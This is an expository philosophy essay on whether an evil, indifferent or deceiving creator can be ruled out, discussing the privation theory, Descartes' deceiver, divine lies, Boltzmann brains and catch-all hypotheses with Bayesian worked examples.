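Augustine, Avicenna and Aquinas held the privation theory, on which evil is the absence of a good that ought to be there rather than a thing in its own right. Blindness is bad for humans because they ought to see, but it isn't bad for them to lack wings. If evil always depends on good in this way, a wholly evil being could not be the source of everything.

Augustine argued that a wound is only an absence of health, because it doesn't continue to exist somewhere else once a doctor heals it. Collins replies that your health doesn't continue to exist somewhere else when you fall ill either, so by the same reasoning good is only an absence of evil. He thinks both arguments are very poor.

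Page and Baker-Hytch offer a better argument, based on what "good" means. Good books, good cakes and good assassins have no single property in common. Each is good because it meets the standards for its kind, and a bad one is bad because it fails to. So badness, unlike goodness, is a failure to be something. Goodness can also be described as the absence of failure, but Page and Baker-Hytch compare this to describing left-handed writing as writing with the end of a limb that is neither your right hand nor a foot.

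Collins (2024), in *The privation theory of evil and the evil-God challenge*, examines about a dozen arguments for the privation theory and finds that most work equally well in reverse. He is not persuaded by the argument from meaning. Some of its defenders say that nothing can be wholly bad, because a thing can only be a bad something-or-other. But on their account the same is true of "good", which would also rule out a wholly good creator.

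Collins finds it harder to reverse David Oderberg's version of the privation theory, on which good is the fulfilment of a thing's nature and evil is an unmet need. A reversal would need evils that ought to be present, and Collins admits that this is not promising. He objects instead that the theory can't account for pain, which seems to be a feeling and not an absence. Oderberg says that pain is good, though unpleasant, when it correctly draws our attention to an injury. Collins replies that such pain is useful but could still be bad in itself.

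Christophe de Ray also doubts the privation theory, though he argued in an earlier paper, which Collins discusses, that it explains why good and evil are opposites. In *Corruptio boni*, de Ray (2025) holds that the theory faces serious difficulties and proposes that we understand evil as corruption instead. This might still exclude a fundamentally evil being, if something good must exist before anything can corrupt it. Schopenhauer, by contrast, thought that happiness is merely the end of a pain or a desire. Collins sees no obvious way to reverse that argument either, but he doesn't find it conclusive. He thinks it far more plausible that some goods and some evils are absences and others are not.

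Even if the privation theory is true, it may not exclude the creator people worry about. Page and Baker-Hytch allow that there can be good assassins. Collins imagines a demon whose nature is to harm and corrupt. If it did this perfectly, it would be a good demon in Oderberg's sense, and the plagues it made might be good plagues. Under the theory, we couldn't call this demon wholly evil, but we could still fear it. To exclude such a being, a theist has to argue that cruelty would be a defect in any creator, whatever its nature. Many theists believe this, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "good".

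The privation theory does even less to exclude an indifferent creator. If creators ought to care about their creatures, indifference is a privation, just as blindness is. But the theory allows things to lack goods they ought to have, as blind people do, and rules out only a thing that is nothing but evil. It therefore doesn't exclude limited or mixed creators either.

### Whether knowledge of the good moves everyone

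Page and Baker-Hytch also mention the argument that nobody can want something, all things considered, without thinking it good. People who do terrible things would then always be mistaken about what is good. An all-knowing creator couldn't make that mistake, so it would never want anything bad.

Morriston's version of the argument, which requires only some inclination to do what one ought, would exclude a perfectly malicious creator and one with no concern for us at all. But it wouldn't show that the creator was good, because a creator with some inclination to help us could have a much stronger desire for something else. The argument wouldn't exclude a mixed creator, or one that cared slightly about our happiness and much more about how history unfolds as a story.

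Swinburne's appeal to freedom could close this gap if every competing desire were irrational. A desire to torture people may be irrational, but it is less clear that a desire for beauty is. Beauty is good, and a creator who sacrificed our comfort for it might merely be giving it more weight than we would like. The argument from motivation therefore counts more strongly against an evil creator than against Draper's aesthetic one, unless an all-knowing being would also have to weigh goods as a morally perfect one would.

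Many philosophers deny that moral knowledge has to motivate anyone. A teenager may smash a window because it is wrong, and some psychopaths seem able to say which acts are wrong without caring. Defenders of the link reply that such people either feel some reluctance or don't really understand what they are saying. A commenter on *Quick Links* (2014), a post by the blogger exapologist, pointed out that Morriston's argument also seems to need an all-powerful, all-knowing being to be a moral agent. The commenter used the example of an extraterrestrial to argue that this assumption and the claim about motivation can't both be true. At the least, a theist has to explain why a creator utterly unlike us would have the duties we have to each other.

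If, as Murphy holds, a creator's reasons to help us don't require it to act, even a creator that recognised those reasons might be free to ignore us. *Murphy's Anselmian theism and the problem of evil* replies that a reason can still motivate a creator most strongly without requiring it to act. A theist who wants to exclude indifference therefore has to say that a creator would be strongly moved to promote our welfare, which makes it harder to explain why so many people suffer.

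### Where moral truth comes from

Page and Baker-Hytch add that an evil creator fits only some views about what makes things good. They name four views after philosophers associated with them, but don't claim that the philosophers held exactly these views. The first three columns below follow their discussion, and the last covers whether each view would protect us.

| View | What makes something good | Could a creator be evil? | Could a creator want to torment us? |
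| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomistic | It fulfils the function that its God-given nature sets | No | Yes, unless cruelty is a defect in a creator |
| Ockhamist | The creator wills it | No | Yes, and our torment would be good |
| Augustinian | It resembles the creator's loving character | No | Only if we drop the assumption that this character is loving |
| Platonist | It meets a standard independent of the creator | Yes | Yes |

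Page and Baker-Hytch think that the hypothesis of an evil creator therefore depends on the Platonist view, which they consider less plausible because it makes something other than God fundamental. They also consider the view that moral truth depends on the attitudes of rational beings. Before creation, only the creator would have such attitudes. A malicious creator that approved of its malice wouldn't count as evil, and one that disapproved could exist only if it is possible to want what one believes to be bad.

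The last column shows a weakness in this argument. On the Ockhamist view, a being that wanted to torture us for ever would count as good because it wanted to, so the view excludes an evil creator only by calling it good. Anyone who accepts this view should still compare a kind version of theism with a cruel one. The Augustinian view does exclude a cruel creator, but only by assuming that the creator is loving.

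### Squeezing the evil creator

These views can affect the odds even if nobody is certain of any of them. Page and Baker-Hytch illustrate this with Mary-Jane Watson, who doesn't know that Peter Parker is Spider-Man. The two couldn't possibly be different people, but she can reasonably give some probability to their being different, and lower it when she notices that their voices are alike. We can likewise be unsure whether an evil creator is possible. Page and Baker-Hytch say that theses excluding an evil creator "squeeze" its probability. If the probability that at least one of these theses is true is n, then the probability of an evil creator is at most 1 − n.

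Several doubtful theses can together give a substantial n. If the privation theory has a probability of 0.3, the claim about motivation has a probability of 0.4, and the two are independent, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58. We can't add the probabilities, because both theses might be true.

Suppose that n is 0.6. The probability of an evil creator can then be no higher than 0.4, but that limit makes no difference to someone who already put the probability at 0.01. These theses matter more for their effect on the odds between a good creator and an evil one. Suppose that the two would be equally probable if we ignored the theses, and that taking them into account multiplies the evil creator's probability by 0.4 and leaves the good creator's unchanged. The odds in favour of the good creator are then 2.5 to 1. If the good creator also gained the probability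 that the evil one lost, the odds would be 1.6 to 0.4, or 4 to 1.

The factor depends heavily on n.

| Probability that an evil creator is impossible (n) | Odds of a good creator to an evil one |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

Page and Baker-Hytch think that n is quite high. But if half of an estimate of 0.6 came from views like the Ockhamist one, on which a cruel creator is merely called good, then n should be 0.3 and the odds would be only about 1.4 to 1.

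A critic can also lower the probability of a good creator, since some philosophers argue that no being could be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Page and Baker-Hytch reply that if such an argument succeeded, nobody would need the evil-god challenge to refute theism. That is true, but an argument we are unsure about still affects the odds, as their own arguments against an evil creator do. If m is the probability that a good creator is impossible, and n the probability that an evil one is, the odds of good to evil become (1 − m)/(1 − n). With m at 0.3 and n at 0.6, they fall from 2.5:1 to 1.75:1. An argument that no being could be all-powerful or all-knowing would count equally against both creators, so it would not change the odds between them.

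If a good creator is 2.5 times as probable as an evil one before the evidence is weighed, that advantage matters when the evidence is equally or almost equally probable given either creator. But evidence three times as probable given an evil creator as given a good one would more than cancel it.

Lowering the probability of an evil creator also does little to make theism probable overall. Suppose that there are only four possibilities, a good creator, an evil one, an indifferent one and no creator, and that each starts at 0.25. If the evil creator loses 60% of its probability and the other three share the loss equally, the good creator rises only to 0.30. If Morriston's argument also halved the indifferent creator's original 0.25, and the good creator and no creator split both losses equally, each would rise to about 0.39. Theism would then be much more probable than either rival creator,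 but only as probable as the hypothesis that nobody made the universe.

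## Can a deceiving creator be ruled out?

A creator could deceive us only about its own character. The stars would be where astronomers say they are, and our friends would exist, but the being who made them would not be the kind that many people worship. We might hope to detect this deception, because the rest of our evidence would be sound. A creator could also deceive us about nearly everything, including the existence of the stars and our friends. We would then have no sound evidence with which to detect the deception.

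### Descartes and the truthful God

In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes set out to doubt whatever he could. His senses had sometimes misled him, and dreams had seemed as real as waking life. Even in a dream two and three make five, but Descartes supposed that an all-powerful being might make him go wrong every time he added them. He could still be certain that he existed, because he had to exist to be deceived.

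To recover his other beliefs, Descartes argued that God must exist, because only a perfect being could have given him his idea of a perfect being. He held that a wish to deceive shows malice or weakness, which a perfect being lacks, so God would not have given him a mind that went wrong even when he used it properly. *The Theist's Defeater* (Howell 2019) points out that this argument vindicates atheists' minds as well as believers'. But Descartes thought believers had a higher level of knowledge, because they knew that God guaranteed the reliability of their minds.

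The theologian Antoine Arnauld pointed out that this reasoning is circular. Descartes trusted his clear and distinct perceptions because God exists and is no deceiver, but he relied on those same perceptions to prove that God exists. A being that could make him go wrong in adding two and three could surely make him go wrong in a longer proof. Descartes answered that we can't doubt a clear perception while we are attending to it, and that we need God only to trust conclusions whose proofs we are no longer thinking about. This may explain why he felt certain, but a deceiver could make an invalid step feel as compelling as a valid one.

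Thomas Hobbes questioned the premise that a perfect being would never deceive. He argued that nobody blames doctors who deceive patients for their health, or fathers who deceive children for their own good. Descartes replied that it would be contradictory for God to intend to deceive, a reply that Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, finds disappointing. Hobbes's objection seems good. If perfect goodness sometimes requires a lie, proving that our creator is good wouldn't prove that it always tells the truth.

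### A creator's word

Suppose a voice from the sky announces that it made us and that it is good. A good creator might say this with a probability of, for example, 0.9. An evil creator that wanted us to trust it would be about as likely to say the same thing. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the announcement barely changes the odds between a good creator and an evil one.

Not every evil creator would want our trust. If half of them would make the announcement with a probability of 0.9 and the other half would never make it, its probability given an evil creator is 0.45. The announcement is then twice as likely given a good creator, so even odds become 2 to 1 in favour of a good creator. But this gain happens only once, because it comes from excluding evil creators that wouldn't pretend to be good. If the remaining ones would repeat the claim as readily as a good creator would,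 hearing it again wouldn't change the odds.

Deeds can be better evidence than words because a deceiver may have to give something up to perform them. A swindler can call himself honest without losing anything, but he loses money when he pays his debts. Similarly, an evil creator that healed a sick child would give up some of the misery it wanted. Healings are therefore stronger evidence of a good creator than announcements are, unless an evil creator would expect our trust to produce more misery later, just as swindlers often pay their first few investors in full to attract more money.

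Law used this sort of deception to defend the symmetry between good and evil creators. In a passage that Gel quotes, he suggests that an evil creator might increase the world's evil by hiding its character, and could easily deceive us. Law also thought that conflicting revelations would suit such a creator. It could appear to several peoples as the one true God, give them incompatible instructions, and perform miracles to convince them all, which would lead them to fight.

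A good creator would have some reason to make its message clear. If conflicting revelations had a probability of 0.2 given a good creator and 0.6 given an evil one, they would favour the evil one by 3 to 1. Theists can reply that people garbled a true message, or that they would have found something else to fight about, and both replies would narrow the gap between the two probabilities. Conflicting revelations still aren't much of a reason to believe in an evil creator, because we would expect them at least as strongly if there were no creator and people had invented their religions separately.

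Calum Miller, as Gel reports, offers theists a more general defence. Most people take religious experiences and miracle stories as signs that God is good, and we normally trust appearances. Miller compares the claim that God is secretly evil to a grand conspiracy theory. The comparison works well against a creator that fakes the whole world, which would have to make an enormous number of false appearances fit together. But a creator can misrepresent its character with a single lie, which we might expect a malicious being to tell. If 80 per cent of evil creators would pose as good, assuming that ours does so multiplies the prior probability of the evil-creator hypothesis by 0.8, which is a small reduction. Appearances are also mixed, because childhood cancer doesn't look like the work of a good creator.

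### Would a good creator lie?

Wielenberg cites the film *Life Is Beautiful*, in which a father persuades his small son that the concentration camp they are in is an elaborate game. Few viewers think worse of him for the lie. A good creator might have similar reasons to lie to us, perhaps including some we couldn't understand.

Sceptical theists hold that our failure to see a reason for some evil is little evidence that there is none. Wielenberg argues that, if so, our failure to see a good reason for God to lie is also little evidence that there is none. It would follow that, for all we know, the promise of eternal life to everyone who believes in Christ is a justified lie. Wielenberg concludes that sceptical theists must either accept this, which conflicts with any religion that claims to know some things solely because God has said them, or admit that their reply to the problem of evil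 fails.

Aaron Segal responded in 2011 that sceptical theism is too modest to have this consequence. Bergmann's doubts about whether we know a representative sample of goods and evils don't imply that God lies, or that we have no other grounds for trust. Many philosophers hold that we may believe what someone tells us, such as a stranger telling us the time, unless we have a reason to doubt it. A critic can answer that if a speaker may well have reasons for lying that we could never detect, that is a reason for doubt, though it is hard to say how strong a reason.

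In 2012, Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson accepted that we can't say what God would do all things considered, but argued that God would tell the truth other things being equal. They think this is enough for us to reasonably believe what God says, because we reasonably believe other people while knowing that people sometimes lie.

*Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* argues that "other things being equal" can mean two things. It can describe what usually happens, as when we say that, other things being equal, cats live for more than six years. Tiddles the cat will therefore probably live that long. It can also describe what would happen if nothing interfered, as when we say that, other things being equal, John would be naked at home because he likes to be. But John lives with people who are easily offended, so he usually wears clothes, and we can't infer that he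 is naked from his being at home. God's preference for honesty might be like John's preference for nudity. To predict what God will do, we would have to know how often other considerations outweigh that preference, and sceptical theists say that we don't. We have a fair idea of how often this happens with other people, because their reasons are much like ours and we have long experience of their telling the truth. Law (2014), in *Sceptical theism and a lying God*, also defends Wielenberg against Segal and against McBrayer and Swenson, and gives two further arguments for the same conclusion.

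McBrayer and Swenson's position is stronger than the example of John suggests. If you knew what John liked but nothing about his household, you would be wise to phone before visiting. Likewise, knowing only that a creator dislikes lying gives us some reason to expect the truth from it. But by the same reasoning, a good creator's dislike of suffering gives us some reason to expect less suffering than we see. Sceptical theists who defend God's promises in this way therefore revive the argument from evil. They could avoid this by claiming that unknown reasons often outweigh God's concern for our welfare but rarely God's honesty. They would need evidence for that claim, and the obvious place to look is in what God has said before.

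Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, finds a record of deception there. He now agrees that modest versions of sceptical theism don't make divine lies a serious possibility, but he thinks the vast amount of evil that nobody can explain does. If God exists and permits all of it, we evidently understand very little about why God does things, a view he calls opaque theism. A baby may grasp that her mother wants her to be well and still have no idea why her mother is letting a stranger stick a needle in her. Even so, we could perhaps trust a God we didn't understand if everything that God had told us about the future had come true.

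Wielenberg argues that some of the Christian God's predictions have not come true. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus describes the angels gathering the elect and says that "this generation will not pass away" until it has happened. Early Christians expected to see this but died without seeing it. Wielenberg also counts the Incarnation as a deception, because God spent years passing for an ordinary man. He compares a believer to a customer whose waiter has already poisoned other people for unknown reasons. The customer can't know whether this cup is poisoned. Wielenberg concludes that we likewise can't gain knowledge of the future from God's promises, though they may be true.

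The weakest part of this argument is its use of Jesus's prediction about "this generation" as evidence that God deceives. Non-Christians think Jesus was simply mistaken. Some Christians say that the predicted events have already happened in a less obvious form, and others say that he meant a different generation. Wielenberg finds both readings unnatural, and he may be right, but a Christian can reasonably think that an unnatural reading is more probable than that God deliberately deceived people. Theists who aren't Christians don't need to defend the passage.

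A mixed record needn't destroy trust. If eighteen of someone's twenty checkable predictions had come true, you would be fairly confident about the next one, even if you never learned why the other two failed. But the promise of eternal life may be an exception. Someone who lies only out of kindness will lie when it does the most good, and a false promise of heaven could comfort billions of people who could never check it.

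This affects how much a theodicy can gain from such a promise. In an earlier example, life after death had a probability of 0.2 given a good creator. Suppose a good creator who had arranged it would promise it with a probability of 0.9. If a good creator who hadn't arranged it would tell a kind lie and promise it anyway with a probability of 0.1, then hearing the promise raises the probability of life after death to 0.69. If the probability of a kind lie were 0.45, the promise would raise the probability of life after death only to 0.33. With the other figures from that example, the probability of our suffering given a good creator would rise from 0.20 to 0.57 in the first case and to 0.30 in the second.

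### An evil creator and a reliable mind

Gel argues that an evil creator would probably deceive us about more than itself, because it would enjoy deceiving us and could use deception to hurt us more. Gel imagines such a creator giving a man called Smith a seemingly normal life, with a wife and children he loves. At intervals the creator ends the illusion, tells Smith that none of it was real, and tortures him. It then wipes his memory and starts again. A good creator, by contrast, would want us to seek the truth, appreciate beauty and love each other, and we need broadly reliable minds to do any of these.

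Gel combines this with his Anti-Skepticism Principle. Under this principle, we should prefer the hypothesis on which our minds are less likely to be radically unreliable, other things being equal. If other things are equal between good and evil creators, as the evil-god challenge assumes, it follows that we should prefer the good-creator hypothesis.

To illustrate the principle in general terms, Gel compares a hypothesis on which our minds have a 95 per cent chance of being radically unreliable with a rival on which the chance is 5 per cent. Suppose these figures held for an evil and a good creator respectively. If we could count the reliability of our minds as evidence, it would be 19 times as probable given the good creator (0.95/0.05), and even odds would become 19 to 1 in the good creator's favour.

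Someone trapped in a perfect illusion would be as sure as we are that their mind is reliable. If a good creator and an evil one start out equally likely, and our only evidence is that things seem normal, they remain equally likely, because either would make things seem normal. If our minds have a 0.95 chance of being reliable under a good creator and a 0.05 chance under an evil one, the overall probability that they are reliable is ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.05, or 0.5. Almost nobody can accept an even chance that their mind is unreliable, so people naturally reason in the other direction, from confidence in their minds to doubt about an evil creator.

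Let U be the claim that our minds are radically unreliable. The probability that there is an evil creator *and* that U is true can't exceed the probability of U, so

P(evil creator) ≤ P(U) / P(U|evil creator).

Someone who gives U a probability of 0.01, and agrees that an evil creator would make U 95 per cent likely, must give an evil creator a probability of at most about 0.011. This limit holds however well an evil creator explains the world's misery. It doesn't single out a good creator, because any hypothesis on which our minds are probably reliable avoids it.

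Both numbers on the right-hand side are open to dispute. John Collins thinks that an evil creator might well not deceive us, because people who want to harm each other need to perceive the world fairly accurately, and a brain in a vat can't harm anyone. Gel replies that an all-powerful creator could deceive us and still have us harm each other. It could let us see our enemies clearly and deceive us about our friends, or secretly swap them, so that we hurt the people we meant to help. It could also cause Smith real terror by giving him a convincing illusion of being tortured by giant spiders.

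Gel is right that an evil creator doesn't need reliable minds to cause pain. But if it also wants people to be guilty, as Law suggests, it has to let them know what they are doing. A man who stabs his friend because a demon has made the friend look like an attacking wolf isn't guilty. An evil creator that cared mostly about guilt might leave us with reliable minds most of the time. If P(U|evil creator) were 0.1 instead of 0.95, the upper limit on the probability of an evil creator would rise from about 0.011 to 0.1.

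Estimating the other number, P(U), raises the problem of Descartes' circle again. If you must rule out an evil creator before you can trust your mind, you can't rely on your mind to rule one out. Descartes thought that atheists could never be free of this doubt. Others hold that we may start by trusting our minds, just as we start by thinking it very unlikely that we are brains in vats. On that view Gel's argument isn't circular, but atheists are as entitled to that starting point as theists are.

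If there is a good creator, it is also not fully committed to giving people reliable minds. For most of history, people were badly wrong about the sun and the age of the universe. Gel replies that, unlike Smith's errors, these are ones we could overcome in time with the minds we had. But a farmer who died in 1200 never overcame them. Some people with brain injuries are convinced that impostors have replaced their families, and they cannot correct this belief by investigating. Such a creator therefore permits some deception of the kind that Gel thinks only an evil one would enjoy. His argument survives because it requires only that such deception be much less common under a good creator.

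Perhaps theists can avoid this circularity through a priori reasoning, which doesn't depend on experience. In *Evilism and the a priori* (2020), Milburn argues that there are credible a priori grounds for thinking that the first cause is all-good, and none for thinking that it is all-evil. This would give theists a reason to explain away the world's evil, but give believers in an evil creator no such reason to explain away its good.

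If Milburn is right about the a priori grounds, they raise the prior probability of a good creator. But they can't refute Descartes' deceiver, who could tamper with our reasoning as easily as with our sight. The theist does gain a coherent position, in which reason supports a good creator who would have given us trustworthy powers of reason. This coherence counts in the position's favor but doesn't prove it, because our reasoning could seem trustworthy to us even if a deceiver had corrupted it, just as a dishonest witness will still say he is honest. The voice from the sky proved little for the same reason.

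Gel allows that his principle might be a practical reason for preferring a good creator rather than evidence for one. Suppose a woman's symptoms fit either migraine or early dementia, the two are equally likely, and tests can't yet tell them apart. She may dread dementia because she couldn't trust her memory, but her dread doesn't make migraine any more likely. Radical deception differs from dementia in that nothing she could do would help. If her mind is hopeless, it won't matter what she assumes, and if it is sound, she will do much better by relying on it. This is an excellent reason to go on using our minds, but it doesn't lower the probability that an evil creator made them.

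### When a hypothesis undermines its own support

Nadia reads in a laboratory report that someone has put a drug in her coffee, and that the drug makes people hallucinate laboratory reports. If she believes the report, she has good reason to think she is hallucinating it, and so no reason to believe it. On this evidence, she can't rationally conclude that she took the drug, though there may still be a drug in her coffee.

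A belief in an evil creator can undermine itself in the same way. Someone might infer an evil creator from fine-tuning and the amount of suffering in the world. But if such a creator probably deceives us about nearly everything, there may be no physical constants and nobody else to suffer, and the argument loses its premises. Hendricks reaches a related conclusion, that belief in an evil creator would probably be unjustified even if there were one. This may answer the question of whether the belief is as reasonable as theism, but it doesn't show that there is no evil creator.

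Evidence can also support a hypothesis that makes deception more likely without making deception itself more likely. For example, on some models in modern physics, the universe will last so long after the stars have died that atoms drifting at random will now and then form a working brain in empty space, complete with false memories. There would be so many of these "Boltzmann brains" that they would make up most of the beings with experiences exactly like yours. It seems to follow that if the evidence supports such a model, you are probably one of them.

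The physicist Sean Carroll responds by rejecting such models. He calls them cognitively unstable, because if you were a Boltzmann brain you would have no real astronomical evidence for them. Gel cites this as a precedent for his own principle. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, think that we can accept the models and still trust our senses. This depends on whether your experiences are more probable if you are a Boltzmann brain than if you are an ordinary observer. If the prior odds against being one were 100 to 1, your experiences would have to be a hundred times as probable for a Boltzmann brain to make the odds even. In fact they are less probable, because a brain formed by atoms coming together at random could have any jumble of experiences. Huemer gave much the same reason in the case of the brain in a vat.

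Evidence can support the model without making it more likely that you are a Boltzmann brain, even if the model itself makes that more likely. Dogramaci and Schoenfield illustrate this with a roulette wheel. Learning that the ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes it more likely that it landed on 3 or 4. But learning that it landed on 1 or 2 rules out its having landed on 3 or 4.

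The same can happen with an evil creator. Suppose that a good creator would never radically deceive us, and that half of all evil creators would. Suppose also that our evidence is a coherent experience of a world with a great deal of misery. Because a deceiver could give us any experiences at all, suppose it is only a tenth as likely to give us these as an evil creator that does not deceive us.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
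| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good creator | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.73 |
| Evil creator, reliable minds | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.24 |
| Evil creator, radical deception | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.123 | 1.00 (rounded) |

The evidence raises the probability of an evil creator from 0.10 to about 0.27 but lowers the probability of radical deception from 0.05 to about 0.02, even though an evil creator makes such deception more likely. A person who came to believe in an evil creator on this evidence would think there was only a 9 per cent chance that it was deceiving them, so their belief would not undermine itself as Nadia's does.

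The result depends on the deceiver's low likelihood. If deceivers were as likely as other evil creators to provide our experiences, the probability of radical deception would rise from 0.05 to 0.20, and someone who believed in an evil creator would have to think it as likely as not that their evidence was fake. The comparison with Boltzmann brains is less helpful here because a creator, unlike drifting atoms, might choose to give us a coherent illusion. Dogramaci and Schoenfield assume from the start that we may dismiss Descartes' deceiver, so their argument can't be a reason for dismissing it.

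They also reject a rule that would help Gel, which is that you should think yourself equally likely to be any observer in your universe whose evidence matches yours. An all-powerful creator could trap as many copies of Smith as it liked. If it had made a million trapped copies for every Smith with a real family, then under the rule, any Smith who believed in this creator should conclude that his family was almost certainly an illusion. Without the rule, the number of copies doesn't settle whether his family is real.

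Gel thinks that an indifferent creator may raise the same worry as an evil one. Such a creator would have no wish to deceive us or to prevent our errors, and might leave our minds to evolution. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that unguided evolution selects for survival and not for truth, so if our minds evolved that way, we have little reason to trust them. His argument is aimed at people who think there is no creator or other supernatural being, but it would apply equally to an indifferent creator.

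The worry is more serious for some beliefs than for others. An antelope that can't tell a lion from a bush won't leave many descendants, so evolution gives us reason to expect fairly accurate beliefs about lions. But being right about who made the universe didn't help our ancestors survive. If an indifferent creator left our minds to evolution, we can probably trust them about what is in front of us, but we should be less confident of any long argument about creators, including an argument that ours is indifferent.

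## How should hypotheses that nobody has thought of be counted?

Even if a good creator is more probable than an evil, indifferent or deceiving one, the truth may be something that nobody has thought of. The catch-all is the hypothesis that none of the stated hypotheses is true. Adding it makes any list of hypotheses complete, but it is hard to say how probable it is, and harder still to say what we should expect to observe if it is true.

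In a 1962 discussion among statisticians, reprinted as *The "catch-all" factor* (2015), G. A. Barnard argued that we can never list every hypothesis that might explain our data. Leonard Savage agreed that lists can mislead us. We expect the answer to "What is the melting point of californium?" to be a temperature, but this radioactive metal might turn straight into gas or behave like glass. Savage thought we could allow for such surprises by adding "something else" to the list. Barnard replied that we have no idea how likely a penny is to land heads given "something else".

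### What to expect if theism is false

Many arguments about God compare theism only with naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. But the denial of theism also covers every other kind of creator and whatever nobody has thought of. Let T be theism, H₁ to Hₙ its stated rivals and C the catch-all, and suppose that no two of these can be true together. The probability of evidence E if theism is false is then a weighted average:

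P(E|not-T) = P(H₁|not-T) × P(E|H₁) + … + P(Hₙ|not-T) × P(E|Hₙ) + P(C|not-T) × P(E|C).

Draper, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that nobody has tried to calculate this average and that the task seems prohibitively difficult.

Suppose that theism has a prior of 0.4, naturalism 0.2 and an indifferent creator 0.1, which leaves 0.3 for unstated rivals. Suppose also that the evidence has a probability of 0.2 given theism, 0.1 given naturalism and 0.3 given an indifferent creator. The evidence is then twice as probable given theism as given naturalism, but whether it supports theism over its denial depends on how probable it is given the unstated rivals.

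| Likelihood given the unstated rivals | Likelihood given the denial of theism | Posterior of theism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

The evidence raises theism's probability above 0.4 only if the unstated rivals give it a probability below about 0.23.

Savage thought the catch-all was workable as long as we could honestly call it rather improbable. Another statistician, Dennis Lindley, wrote its probability as ε, the letter mathematicians use for a tiny number. Barnard remarked that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance", since ε could be anything up to 1.

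Even a catch-all hypothesis with a small prior can matter if the stated hypotheses all fit the evidence badly. If theism had a prior of 0.4 and the evidence had a probability of only 0.0001 given theism, the product would be 0.00004. A catch-all with a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood of 0.1 would have a product of 0.001, 25 times as large.

Nineteenth-century physicists were choosing between wave and particle theories of light. Salmon describes how David Brewster found that some gases block light of one precise colour while letting almost identical colours through. Neither theory could explain this, and the explanation eventually came from the physics that replaced both. With hindsight, Salmon says, the catch-all, the hypothesis that some other theory was true, was looking very strong. But he calls its likelihood "totally intractable", because to estimate it we would have to guess the future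 history of science.

### Unconceived alternatives

Salmon cites Abner Shimony's view that we should give stated scientific theories fairly low prior probabilities and the catch-all a fairly high one, because scientists have often chosen among theories before anyone had thought of the successful one. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and Kopf applies it to concepts of God.

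Kopf imagines a detective who suspects the butler, the gardener and the victim's partner, and decides that the gardener's guilt best explains the evidence. This is a good reason to arrest the gardener only if the murderer is probably one of the three. Stanford argues that scientists studying the most inaccessible parts of nature have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence already supported and that later scientists accepted. Unless today's scientists are much better at thinking of alternatives, they are probably missing some too.

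Kopf sees signs of the same failure in religion. Ancient Israel first worshipped one god among many and only later concluded that there was no other. Different traditions have also developed very different concepts of God, which we wouldn't expect if each had surveyed all the serious possibilities. Kopf admits that this historical evidence is inconclusive, but adds that if we struggle to think of the right theories about matter, we will probably do no better with whatever is responsible for matter. The argument also applies to atheists who claim to know what ultimate reality is like.

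One of Kopf's examples is John Leslie, who thinks we are parts of a divine mind. Leslie argues that his view explains the world's orderliness, and that "it is hard to see how else it could be explained". This difficulty may show only that Leslie hasn't thought of the right explanation.

Kopf thinks theists can avoid the problem if they don't rely only on comparing explanations. They might deduce a first cause from its effects, or accept a revelation without inferring that it is genuine. But theists may still have to compare explanations to argue that the first cause is good. And someone who accepts a revelation directly still needs a reason to trust its source if a deceiving creator is a serious possibility.

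Some of the variety Kopf describes is variety within theism. Christians and Muslims disagree about the Trinity, but both believe in a good creator. A new doctrine about a good creator would likewise be another version of theism rather than a rival to it.

The argument also doesn't determine how much probability to reserve for unstated rivals. Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, suggest that the priors physicists give to new theories should reflect how often their field's predictions have succeeded. Nobody has a comparable record of successful predictions about creators, so it is hard to show that reserving 0.1 for unstated rivals is more reasonable than reserving 0.6.

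### Countless gods

Lataster (2018) argues in *The Problem of Alternative Monotheisms* that theism is very improbable even if we grant that there is exactly one god. We can produce a rival to theism by changing any of God's attributes. For example, one possible god knows some number of facts, another knows one more, and so on without end. If all these gods are equally plausible and explain the evidence equally well, then theism's probability is one divided by infinity, or effectively zero.

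In a version of the argument that doesn't mention infinity, Lataster argues that theism is unlikely to be true because many single-god hypotheses explain the evidence reasonably well, and at least some explain it better than theism does. This conclusion follows only if the better explanations aren't much less probable than theism to begin with. Lataster thinks they aren't, because some of them differ from theism in just one respect.

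Lataster is not persuaded by Swinburne's argument that unlimited attributes are simpler. Swinburne notes that scientists once preferred to believe that light and gravity travelled infinitely fast, but Lataster points out that they were wrong about both. Two failures don't show that simplicity is a bad guide. Lataster makes a stronger point when he says that even if theism were the most probable single hypothesis, its rivals might together be more probable.

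Lataster describes one of these rivals, a deistic god who creates the world but never interferes with it or reveals anything to us. He argues that such a god would explain the lack of clear signs of a god who wants a relationship with us. He also considers a god who reveals itself to chimpanzees, or who is waiting for cockroaches to outlive us.

In *In defence of natural religion*, Renz and Bell (2024) think philosophers have neglected deism and what they call philosophical theism. Both views hold that a person created the world, without adding doctrines such as the Trinity. A deist's creator doesn't intervene and may not care much about the world, while the creator of philosophical theism does care and may intervene. Renz and Bell don't endorse either view, but they think both have advantages over Christianity and similar religions. Believers in these views avoid extraordinary claims, such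 as that God became human, and don't have to explain how one God can be three persons. They can also rely entirely on philosophical argument, which Renz and Bell consider better support for claims about God than testimony.

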